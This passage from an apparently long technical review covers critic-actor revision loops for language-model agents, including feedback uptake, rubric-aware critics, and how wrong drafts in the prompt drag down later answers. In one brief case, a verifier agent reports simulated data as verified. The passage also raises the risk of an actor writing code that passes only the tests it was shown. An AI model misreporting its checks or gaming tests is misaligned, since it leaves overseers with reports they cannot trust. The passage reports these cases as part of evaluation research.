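Out of 100 rejections, the pipeline repairs about 4 answers and breaks 1, while the discussion repairs about 18 and breaks 10. The discussion is better if breaking a right answer does as much harm as a repair does good. The pipeline is better if breaking a right answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a repair does good, which could easily be the case for a loop that edits working software.

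A bad critic can also look safe because the actor ignores it. Tanveer's actor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 52 of 100 problems right on its first draft. The same model then reviewed those drafts and rejected 18 of the 52 right answers. The actor kept 15 of the 18 and replaced the other 3 with wrong answers. Final accuracy was 58%, but if the actor had also abandoned the 15 right answers it kept, accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it had without review.

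A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, caught fewer of the wrong answers (56% instead of 85%) but rejected only one of the 52 right ones. Accuracy rose to 64%, and no right answer ended up wrong. When the actor must follow a critic's verdicts, the critic's precision therefore matters more than the number of faults it catches.

The better an actor can tell good criticism from bad, the less correct criticism it has to ignore to resist false alarms. In Tanveer's self-review test, the actor changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that the reviewer rejected (78%) but only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%). In the pipeline that Yang and colleagues tested, the executor changed 34% of the rejected wrong answers and 20% of the rejected right ones, so it mostly kept its answer whether or not the reviewer was right. Tanveer's sample is small, but it shows that a single actor can respond to most correct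 rejections and still resist most false ones.

### A smaller model reversed the ranking

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 835 of the problems with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, in the acting roles. The evaluator stayed the same. This time the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems and the discussion solved 58.7%, less than the 60.5% that a single agent solved with retries. The discussion also needed 130 model calls per problem, compared with 23 for the pipeline.

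Uptake still differed in the same direction. The pipeline changed its answer after 9.2% of correct rejections and the discussion after 74.2%, with repair rates of 0.9% and 17.4%. Yet the pipeline won by 7 points while making almost no use of its reviewer. Most of its advantage over the single agent came after failed submissions, since the pipeline and the single agent were less than a point apart at the first submission.

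The coupling rate helps a builder find out why a particular loop isn't fixing its mistakes. It doesn't predict which design will solve the most problems, so a high rate is not a good target in itself.

### How often agents ignore one another

Several research groups have catalogued failures in multi-agent systems, and their figures for ignored input vary widely. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 records of agent runs into 14 types. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of the failures, and a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions made up 13.2%. The mismatch type could include an actor that agrees with a critique but doesn't act on it. Both percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't measure the proportion of critiques that agents ignore.

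A later catalogue, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), examined 95 failed runs from six systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

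Even when agents responded to signs of trouble, they never fully removed the error. They typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

These figures come from a language model's labels of the runs, and Wang and colleagues don't yet have human labels to compare them with. The evidence included web pages and tool results, not just messages from other agents. Because every run had failed, the study can't show how often successful agents overlook such evidence.

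In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which agents could read one another's answers and explanations. In 62.1% of 3,211 failed debates, a wrong framing of the problem persisted after a correction. When they compared failed and successful debates across six of their eight datasets, this happened in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

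So agents can ignore a correction even when they can see it. Adding agents, assigning roles or putting a supervisor in charge did not significantly change how often this happened. Letting the agents retrieve evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The high uptake in the discussion that Yang and colleagues tested may therefore be due more to requiring everyone to approve the current answer than to sharing messages, although the tasks and models also differed.

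Agents also fail to repair errors they found themselves, so the handover between agents is not always the cause. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. When a check showed an error, the error was real about 93% of the time, but the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

### Where to put the critique

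A critique is useful only if an agent can still act on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested this by adding automatic checks that caught false values to a chain of four agents. With no checks, the system corrected 26.6% of the errors. With a check only after the last agent, it corrected 26.3%, because no agent remained to make the correction. With checks after every agent, it corrected 54.0%.

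Even then, the next agent failed to carry the correction forward in 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught. The false value was gone, but the correct one hadn't replaced it. The researchers propose putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. Yang and colleagues tried a similar placement, but without a specific fact to use.

Some systems send criticism through a coordinator. *RingMoClaw* (2026), a research system for satellite and aerial images, sends all the critic's feedback to a main agent, which decides what the other agents should do. This lets one agent settle conflicting advice, but it adds a step where part of the critique can get lost. Builders using this design should record both what the critic wrote and what the working agent receives.

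### Who can submit the draft

The program also needs a rule for when the rounds run out and the critic still objects. In the sequence problem, the pipeline submitted the answer that its reviewer had just rejected. A builder could instead give the actor one more turn, send the dispute to a test or a person, or submit the draft with the objection attached.

Changing which agent has the final say can improve a pipeline's results. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4%.

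Requiring every reviewer to approve makes criticism harder to bypass, but it also lets any one reviewer block the output. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which studied agents searching for mathematical proofs, traced a verification failure to unanimous approval combined with a "fail-closed" rule, which counts a check that breaks down as a rejection. With both rules in place, one technical fault can block a correct proof.

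Tanveer used the opposite rule and counted an empty or unreadable review as approval. That protected correct answers, but 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b were unreadable, so those drafts went through with no effective review. Treating such a review as missing and running it again is safer.

### Whether every point needs a change

A program can most easily check whether the actor has addressed a point when the critique includes a test. For the median function, the critic could supply the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the expected result, 2.5. The program would then run the revised function on that list before accepting the actor's claim to have fixed the bug.

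Requiring a change is more reasonable when the critic has solid evidence. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the model repaired 80 to 97% of flagged errors when the checker gave it the correct fact from a database, such as a compound's formula. When another checker flagged a problem without supplying a fact, only 46% of the new answers were right. Forcing a change without such a fact may replace one wrong answer with another.

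A builder could therefore require the actor to either make a change or give a reason for refusing on each point, and have the program check whichever it gives. None of these studies tested such a rule, but it would avoid the main weakness of forced acknowledgement without forcing the actor to act on every false alarm. If the critic wrongly said that the median of 3, 1, 2 was 1.5, the actor could leave the function unchanged and point to the test that expects 2.

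## Writing feedback that the actor can act on

A critique can reach the actor in time and in the right place and still be too vague to act on. A writer told that "the argument is weak" doesn't know which argument is weak or what would strengthen it. Several recent experiments varied only the content of the feedback, and it helped most when it gave the actor new information and identified the requirement that the draft failed to meet. When the work has no single right answer, the critic usually needs the grading criteria to give such feedback.

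### Feedback compared with a plain retry

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measures how much feedback helps beyond the benefit of another try. Models had up to ten attempts at each problem. In one condition, the model just tried again after a wrong answer. In the others, it also received criticism, either from itself or from another model. The critics didn't see the right answers, but they did see test results on programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

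| Task | Plain retry | Own criticism | Best outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Programming contests | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Language puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Self-criticism added less than 5 points on every task except the grid puzzles. The best outside critic added 9 to 17 points, but the researchers chose that critic for each actor after seeing the results, which slightly inflates the gain. A model's own skill at a task only roughly predicted how useful it was as a critic. In 29 to 41% of the comparisons between two critics, the one that solved fewer problems itself gave more useful feedback.

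*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) made a similar comparison on a narrower task, translating English requirements into a formal language that describes how signals change over time. The normal feedback identified the faulty part of the translation. When the researchers replaced it with a message that the translation was wrong and the model should try again, accuracy fell by 9.6 to 26.5 points across four models, and it fell most for the two smallest.

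### The Seq@K study

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, turned the comparison with retries into a standard measure. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of K independent attempts. Seq@K is the share it solves within K attempts when it can see its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. With three attempts, the difference looks like this:

- Pass@3: task → draft 1; task → draft 2; task → draft 3
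- Seq@3: task → draft 1; task + draft 1 + feedback → draft 2; task + drafts 1 and 2 + feedback on both → draft 3

Both measures use the same formula:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le t\le K} V_i(Y_{i,t})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $Y_{i,t}$ is attempt $t$ at task $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The model writes each $Y_{i,t}$ from the task alone for Pass@K, and from the task plus earlier attempts and feedback for Seq@K. A run ends when an attempt passes, so Seq@K can't measure how often further revision would break a correct answer.

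Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7 benchmarks. MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro cover Python programming, HealthBench covers medical questions, ResearchRubrics covers research reports, and AdvancedIF tests how well models follow complicated instructions. The other two are parts of CLBench. DKR tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, and the other part tests applying a system of rules. Outside programming, most comparisons used about 30 tasks per model, so one task accounts for about 3 percentage points.

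Models can rank very differently when they get feedback than when they retry independently. On AdvancedIF, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest Pass@5 of seven models (50%), but with feedback it solved every task and tied for first. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the gain from independent retries had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08).

This matters when choosing an actor. Yen and colleagues simulated the choice with four models and ten trial tasks from HumanEval Pro. Models chosen for the best Pass@5 went on to solve an average of 70.8% of new tasks when they had feedback, while those chosen for the best Seq@3 solved 96.8%. The Seq@3 trial also cost less ($0.81 instead of $1.02).

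### How often revisions address the feedback

To see what models did with feedback, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions. For each one, it listed the changes requested in the feedback and judged whether the next attempt included them. It found that 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 44% addressed all of it. A second Claude model labelled a sample of 165 revisions and put 80% of them in the same category. The researchers have no human labels for comparison.

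On the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

In one task, the model had to write a function that detects when an account's balance drops below zero, and another that does this for several accounts. By mistake, the prompt gave both functions the same name. The tests called the second one `any_account_below_zero`, a name that appeared only in the feedback. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted its original code twice more. On its fourth attempt, it noted the mismatch and called it a copy-paste error but kept the old name, and its fifth attempt was the same as its first.

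Other revisions changed something the feedback hadn't mentioned. GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs and had instructions to decline other topics. A user asked it whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that GPT-5.2 had answered the question instead of declining it. The model still answered in all five attempts and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

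### When a pass or fail verdict is enough

The simplest feedback is a statement that the attempt failed. In programming, this alone helped Sonnet a great deal. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval Pro tasks that each model solved within five attempts.

| Model | Independent attempts | Pass or fail verdict | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
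| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Sonnet gained 26 points from the verdict here and 17 on MBPP Pro, while DeepSeek and Qwen gained at most about 3 points on either benchmark. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gains to its ability to work out for itself why the code failed.

On DKR, a verdict added only about 1 point on average across six models. A model can check its code against the task description, but it may be unable to guess an unstated requirement. In one DKR task, the assistant coaches women in strength training and has to turn down a user who plays on a men's netball team. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused on all five attempts but always gave the team as the reason, while the grading rubric required the refusal to cite the user's gender.

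### Showing the critic the rubric

Yen and colleagues then tested whether a critic that can read the rubric gives better feedback. On DKR, they took the requirements that a model's first attempt failed and counted how many its best later attempt met. The figures combine results from five models on 30 tasks each.

| What the actor received | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
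| Pass or fail verdict | 34.4% |
| Critique from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Critique from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Without the rubric, the critic was no more useful than a retry. It was apparently worse for Claude Opus 4.7, which met 26.0% of the failed requirements with this critic and 37.2% with independent attempts.

For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the critics differed in style as well as in whether they had the rubric. The critic with the rubric gave direct instructions, while the critic without it asked leading questions. For the other three models, both critics asked questions, and the rubric still made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 44.0% to 74.6%, Gemini 3 Flash from 42.0% to 69.8%, and Qwen3.6 Max from 30.7% to 72.2%. Critique style therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

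This is consistent with the results of Cupiał and colleagues, whose outside critics helped without seeing the answers. A mathematics problem specifies what counts as a solution, so a capable critic can look for the mistake, but a request for advice or a review often leaves out much of what the grader will look for.

### Knowing what to fix

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question with a larger set of tasks, 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and a response passes only if it satisfies every one. The model tries to improve its response either without feedback (self-directed refinement) or after being told which checklist items it failed (guided refinement). Lee and colleagues tested 34 models, with up to five attempts each. The table shows the percentage of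 responses that passed for a few of these models.

| Model | First attempt | Fifth attempt, self-directed | Fifth attempt, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points on its own, but most of the larger models passed nearly everything once feedback identified the items they had failed. The small Llama model still failed most problems, so guidance doesn't make up for a weak actor.

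The models might do badly alone because they can't find the faults or because they can't fix them. To find out which, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist without marking the items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%, about 70% of the way to its guided score. Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 4.6% to 48.2%, about two-thirds of the way. So most of the difficulty came from not knowing the requirements. A builder who can't run a separate critic may get much of the benefit by putting the requirements in the actor's prompt.

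In another test, the feedback covered only half of the checklist. The models fixed the faults it named but struggled with the rest. So if a critic reports only one example of a repeated fault, the actor may not find the others.

### How specific the correction should be

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which planted faults in good responses, also compared more and less specific feedback. One kind of fault was a missing detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive accounts. The feedback explained how to fix the fault, named the fault, or said only that the response was wrong. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of feedback raised the share of faults fixed, compared with no feedback.

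| Feedback | Large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Says the response is wrong | +3.4 | +10.3 |
| Names the fault | +6.3 | +16.7 |
| Explains how to fix it | +9.3 | +31.6 |

The large model found most of the faults without help, so it had less to gain. Comments from real conversations with chatbots helped it more, raising the share of user-reported problems it resolved from 70% to 89%. The small model's share rose from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain, because the automatic judge that produced them agreed only weakly with human annotators.

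A builder who wants to know if feedback works should check whether the fault is gone, since asking a model to pick the better draft can give the wrong answer. In cases where the large model fixed the fault only when it had feedback, the researchers asked a judge model to compare the responses written with and without it. The judge chose the corrected response in only 54.6% of the cases with planted faults and 34% of those from real conversations. It tended to prefer changes in style.

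Specific corrections matter most when the actor can't guess the rule. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) built a recipe service that rejected requests for breaking its own rules, such as a requirement to use a particular certified brand of gluten-free flour. Three models successfully corrected their requests 10 to 20% of the time when they received only a generic error message, 47 to 60% when the message explained which rule they had broken, and 63 to 97% when it also supplied the correction in a machine-readable format.

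Canedo and Chethan credit the last improvement to the structured format. But the structured message also contained the answer, such as the brand name, which the plain explanation left out. The agent program also copied suggested values into the next request, so the model didn't have to act on them unaided. The experiment is good evidence that supplying the missing fact helps, but it can't show that the format matters.

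### Fixing one requirement and breaking another

In the study by Yen and colleagues, many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed, often because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This was more common on DKR and AdvancedIF, where a response must meet several requirements at once, than in programming.

In one case, GPT-5.2 reviewed material for a podcast under 18 requirements and received criticism based on the rubric. These are the requirements it failed on each attempt:

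| Attempt | Requirements failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 |
| 3 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

On its last attempt, GPT-5.2 finally met requirement 4, which was to flag damaging generalisations about groups of people. But it again failed requirement 11, which was to leave content with serious ethical problems unedited, because it suggested new wording for content that it should have referred to someone else. The grader had become more lenient about requirement 16 by then, so the review may have improved less than it appears to in the table.

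Breakages are rare when counted one requirement at a time. With the rubric-aware critic, the best later attempts on DKR failed only 2.1% of the requirements that the first attempts had met. But small risks add up when a response has to meet them all. If a draft meets 15 requirements and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking, the chance that at least one breaks is

$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%$$

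As a precaution, the critique could list the requirements the draft already meets and tell the actor to preserve them. Yen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Keeping the earlier feedback

A summary of the earlier attempts takes up less of the actor's prompt than the full text, but it can leave out details the actor needs. Yen and colleagues compared runs that differed only in whether the actor received the summary or the full text. Summarising lowered the success rate by 14.4 points on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchRubrics and 6.1 on DKR. On AdvancedIF and the two programming benchmarks, it changed the rate by less than 2 points in either direction.

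Cupiał and colleagues also found that showing actors and critics five earlier rounds instead of one raised average accuracy over the ten attempts by about 9 points on olympiad mathematics and 12 on programming contests. The gain in programming was largest when the critic was better at the task than the actor. They tested only Google's Gemma 4 models.

When work has many requirements, a builder should be careful about summarising earlier feedback to save money. This caution doesn't extend to old drafts, because seeing a failed draft can lead the agent to repeat its mistakes.

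### Whether a critic with the rubric gives away the test

A critic that has read the rubric could tell the actor what to write, and the loop's score would then measure how well the critic passes on the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) raised an early form of this objection against loops that use the answer key to decide when to stop. On one set of questions, GPT-4's accuracy started at 95.5%. It rose to 97.5% with the key, but fell to 89.0% after two rounds without it.

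Leaks can also distort comparisons between kinds of feedback. In an early version of the experiment by Canedo and Chethan, plain explanations did about as well as structured corrections, but some of the explanations and some of the task descriptions contained the corrections. A difference between the two kinds of feedback appeared only after the researchers removed both leaks.

Critics seem to withhold the answer most of the time when researchers tell them to. Cupiał and colleagues had a model check the feedback on two benchmarks, and it found leaks in no more than 5% of the messages. Giving critics the answers modestly raised average accuracy over the ten attempts on olympiad mathematics, from 42.8% to 47.5%. The effect was much larger on the language puzzles, where the share solved by the tenth attempt rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, probably because the critics couldn't work out the right correction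 without the answers.

Still, a critic can reveal the requirements without stating the answer. Lee and colleagues wrote most of their checklists from reference answers, so a failed item may contain part of the solution. In the programming tests by Yen and colleagues, the actor could see the expected output of up to two failed tests, and the same tests then graded its next attempt. The feedback included an instruction not to write code that worked only for those cases, but the study had no separate tests to check whether the actor complied. High scores with a rubric therefore show how well models meet requirements they have been given, and probably overstate how well they would do when nobody has written the requirements down.

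The objection has less force when the user writes the rubric and wants work that satisfies it, as in several existing products. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes its Outcomes feature, in which a separate grader tells the agent which of the user's criteria its work failed to meet. The agent then revises the work, for up to three rounds by default. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, task success was up to 10 points higher than with an ordinary prompting loop. One customer, Every, uses the feature to check drafts against its editorial principles. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a similar grader. Software tests and services that check requests against company rules also resemble the rubric-aware condition, since the checker has the rules and can include them in its feedback.

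The resemblance is weaker when a rubric covers only part of what the user cares about. Since the models in RefineBench struggled with faults that the feedback didn't name, a loop's output can meet every written criterion and still be poor. A builder can detect this by withholding some tests or requirements from both the critic and the actor, and using them only to check the final draft.

### Rewriting a vague critique

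The quality of a critique depends partly on the grader's rubric. Anthropic recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because a grader applies vague criteria inconsistently. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) warns that a grader with a loose rubric tends to approve everything. It also recommends telling the grader what to ignore, so that it doesn't send work back over minor style points.

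Their example is an agent writing a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The first draft described demand charges, which are fees based on a station's peak power use, as a major uncertainty, but it gave no figure for them. A vague critic might have written:

> The section on demand charges is thin. Please add more detail and stronger evidence.

The writer could respond with another paragraph of general description. A usable version would be:

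> The draft fails requirement 2, which is to give demand charges as a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. The section describes the charges as a major uncertainty but gives neither figure. The McKinsey page you already cite gives $20 per kilowatt in a footnote. Add that figure to the section and cite the page. Leave the sections on subsidies and break-even use as they are, because they already meet their requirements.

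This follows the feedback format in *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system for developing research ideas. Each piece of feedback in that system identifies the faulty passage, describes the problem and proposes the smallest edit that would fix it. The rewritten critique also states the requirement and rules out changes to the sections that already pass. In the actual run, the grader pointed out the missing figure and mentioned the footnote, and the writer's next draft included the $20 price and a worked example for a 480-kilowatt station.

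The critic should suggest a figure only if it has found one in a source. Otherwise, it should state what is missing and ask the actor to look for it, because an actor that follows instructions well will copy a figure even if the critic made it up.

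## Keeping failed drafts from shaping the next one

The actor usually receives even a precise critique along with the draft it criticises. Madaan and colleagues left every old draft in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. But a language model writes by continuing the text in its prompt. If that text includes a complete, confidently written solution that contains an error, the model becomes more likely to reason along the same lines, and a note that the solution is wrong only partly offsets this. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) named and measured this effect in *Contextual Drag*.

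### What a wrong draft costs

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on eight tasks. Four were sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT, from 2024 and 2025). The other four were a corrected version of MMLU, a test of reasoning about code, the Game of 24 number puzzle, and GPQA. They tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the mathematics because of the cost.

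For each task, the eight open-weight (freely downloadable) models first solved every problem from scratch. The researchers took wrong drafts from the three best models and kept only problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Each model then answered every remaining problem 16 times under each condition. When there was a draft, the researchers prompted the model to check it step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

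The table shows the percentage of right answers on AIME 2024.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

Ten problems is a small set, but the open-weight models also did worse on the larger ones. On 132 GPQA questions, one wrong draft cost them between 6.5 and 30.1 points. The strongest models lost much less. Gemini 3 Pro's fall to 95.0% amounts to six answers out of 160, and GPT-5's largest loss was about 6 points, on HMMT 2025. (The two Gemini models have identical scores in all three conditions on AIME 2025, which may be a copying error.)

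Trying again from the same prompt didn't remove the effect of a wrong draft. Given five tries at each AIME 2024 problem, gpt-oss-20b found the right answer 83.1% of the time with no draft in the prompt and 40.0% of the time with a wrong one.

Wrong drafts occasionally helped. On HMMT 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 21.9% with no draft and 27.0% with two wrong ones. The drafts came from stronger models, so they may have contained useful steps that Qwen3-8B wouldn't have found alone.

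Prompt length can't explain the losses, because a correct draft also lengthens the prompt, yet it raised gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2024 score to 73.1%. The instruction to check the draft explains part of them. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, the same model's score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 41.3%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The instruction made little difference to Qwen3-32B or Nemotron-32B on these problems, and it helped Nemotron-32B on GPQA. The fall from 51.9% to 17.5% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an old draft.

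### Measuring how closely the new answer follows the old one

A draft might lower the model's score just by distracting it, so a lower score doesn't show that the model followed the draft. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the failed draft is $(8-2)\times4+6$, which equals 30. The expression can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation at the top:

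```text
        +
       / \
      ×   6
     / \
    −   4
   / \
  8   2
```

The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of edits that turns one expression's tree into the other's. Each edit inserts, deletes or relabels a node. Here are three possible next answers and their distances from the draft.

| Next answer | Value | Edits from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| $(8-2)\times4-6$ | 18 | 1 |
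| $(6-2)\times4+8$ | 24 | 2 |
| $(8\times6)\div(4-2)$ | 24 | 6 |

The first answer changes only the plus sign. The second swaps the 8 and the 6, and the third has a different structure. The second answer is right even though it is close to the draft, so the distance measures similarity, not quality.

Across the models, answers written with a wrong draft in the prompt were on average closer to that draft than answers written from scratch were. This was still true when the researchers removed the sentence allowing the model to reuse sound ideas. They found the same pattern with two wrong drafts, measuring the distance to the nearer one.

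Some of the resemblance could come from models that wrongly approved the draft and returned it. But the new answers also stayed closer to the draft when the prompt said it was wrong, and generally when the model itself had rejected it. So a model can reject a solution and still build its next attempt in much the same way.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways for a model to learn that its draft was wrong. In one, they told the model repeatedly, in capitals, that the draft was incorrect and that it must not copy the draft's answer. In the other, they used only the ordinary runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft wrong. The table again shows the percentage of right answers on AIME 2024.

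| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 |

The label recovered about half of the loss for the Nemotron models and none of it for gpt-oss-20b. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on all four competition sets. On MMLU, however, five of the six models tested did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft, probably because the draft ruled out one of the options.

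The last column favours the models, because a model is more likely to spot the error on problems it understands well. This may partly explain why Nemotron scored above its no-draft level. The same bias makes gpt-oss-20b's result more convincing, since it stayed 23 points below its no-draft level even in the runs where it had found the error. On the Game of 24, though, gpt-oss-20b did as well after rejecting a draft as it did from scratch.

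The old draft in the prompt may therefore cause some of what looks like feedback resistance. A builder can test this by giving the actor the same critique with and without the draft.

### Repeated rounds compared with fresh attempts

A revision loop repeats this exposure every round. Cheng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b in such a loop, using each answer, right or wrong, as the draft for the next round, and accuracy gradually declined. When they instead sampled independent answers and took the most common one (majority voting), accuracy rose steadily as they added samples.

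The model's scores with right and wrong drafts are enough to produce a decline. On AIME 2024, it answered correctly 73.1% of the time after a right draft and 17.5% after a wrong one. If 51.9% of first drafts are right, the expected accuracy after one revision is

$$0.519 \times 73.1\% + 0.481 \times 17.5\% \approx 46.4\%$$

This estimate is rough because other models wrote the drafts used to measure those two rates. The loop experiment also used one of the models that wrong drafts hurt most, and gave it no outside feedback. The experiment is good evidence against feeding such a model its own unchecked answers, but it doesn't show that output also gets worse in loops with tests or a strong critic.

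### Cleaning up the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of improving the draft before the actor uses it. Both use the same model throughout.

The model first rewrites a draft to correct any mistakes. In a second call, it then solves the problem with the rewritten draft in the prompt.

Filtering takes three model calls. The first gets only the problem and produces a general strategy, without calculations or a final answer. The second gets the strategy and the draft, and lists the steps in the draft that are correct and fit the strategy. The third solves the problem using that list instead of the draft.

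Neither method's final call includes an instruction to check the draft, so the fair comparison is with the run without one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the original draft was wrong.

| Task and model | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025, gpt-oss-20b | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
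| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| GPQA, gpt-oss-20b | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| GPQA, Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

Filtering was more reliable than revision overall, though revision sometimes did better on competition mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model revising a bad draft is already influenced by it, while a strategy written without the draft gives the model an independent basis for judging the draft.

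When a draft is already known to be wrong, starting again without it is usually at least as accurate as either method and costs at most half as much. Both methods usually beat leaving the draft unchanged. But across six models and eight tasks, the filtered draft beat an attempt with no draft in only 19 of 48 cases, and the revised draft did so in 12.

### Training the model to start over

Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to start over. They built 80,000 examples, half with a wrong draft and half with a right one. Each wrong-draft example combined a correct rejection with a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. Each right-draft example combined a correct approval with the draft's own answer.

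| Competition | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before training | Right draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

Even after training, the model scored lower with a wrong draft than it originally had with no draft. With a right draft, training lowered its score by 22 to 28 points, although half the examples had taught it to reuse right drafts. Averaged over the four competitions, training raised scores by 9 points on wrong drafts and lowered them by 25 on right ones, so it would improve the overall score only if about 73% or more of the drafts were wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right final answers raised scores on wrong drafts by only 2 to 5 points.

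A program can produce similar behaviour without training the model. It first calls the model to check the draft. If the model approves the draft, the program returns it unchanged. If the model rejects it, a new call attempts the task without the draft in its prompt, so the rejected draft can't influence the new answer. The result still depends on the check, since a false rejection replaces a right answer with a new attempt that may fail.

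### Earlier errors in long tasks and conversations

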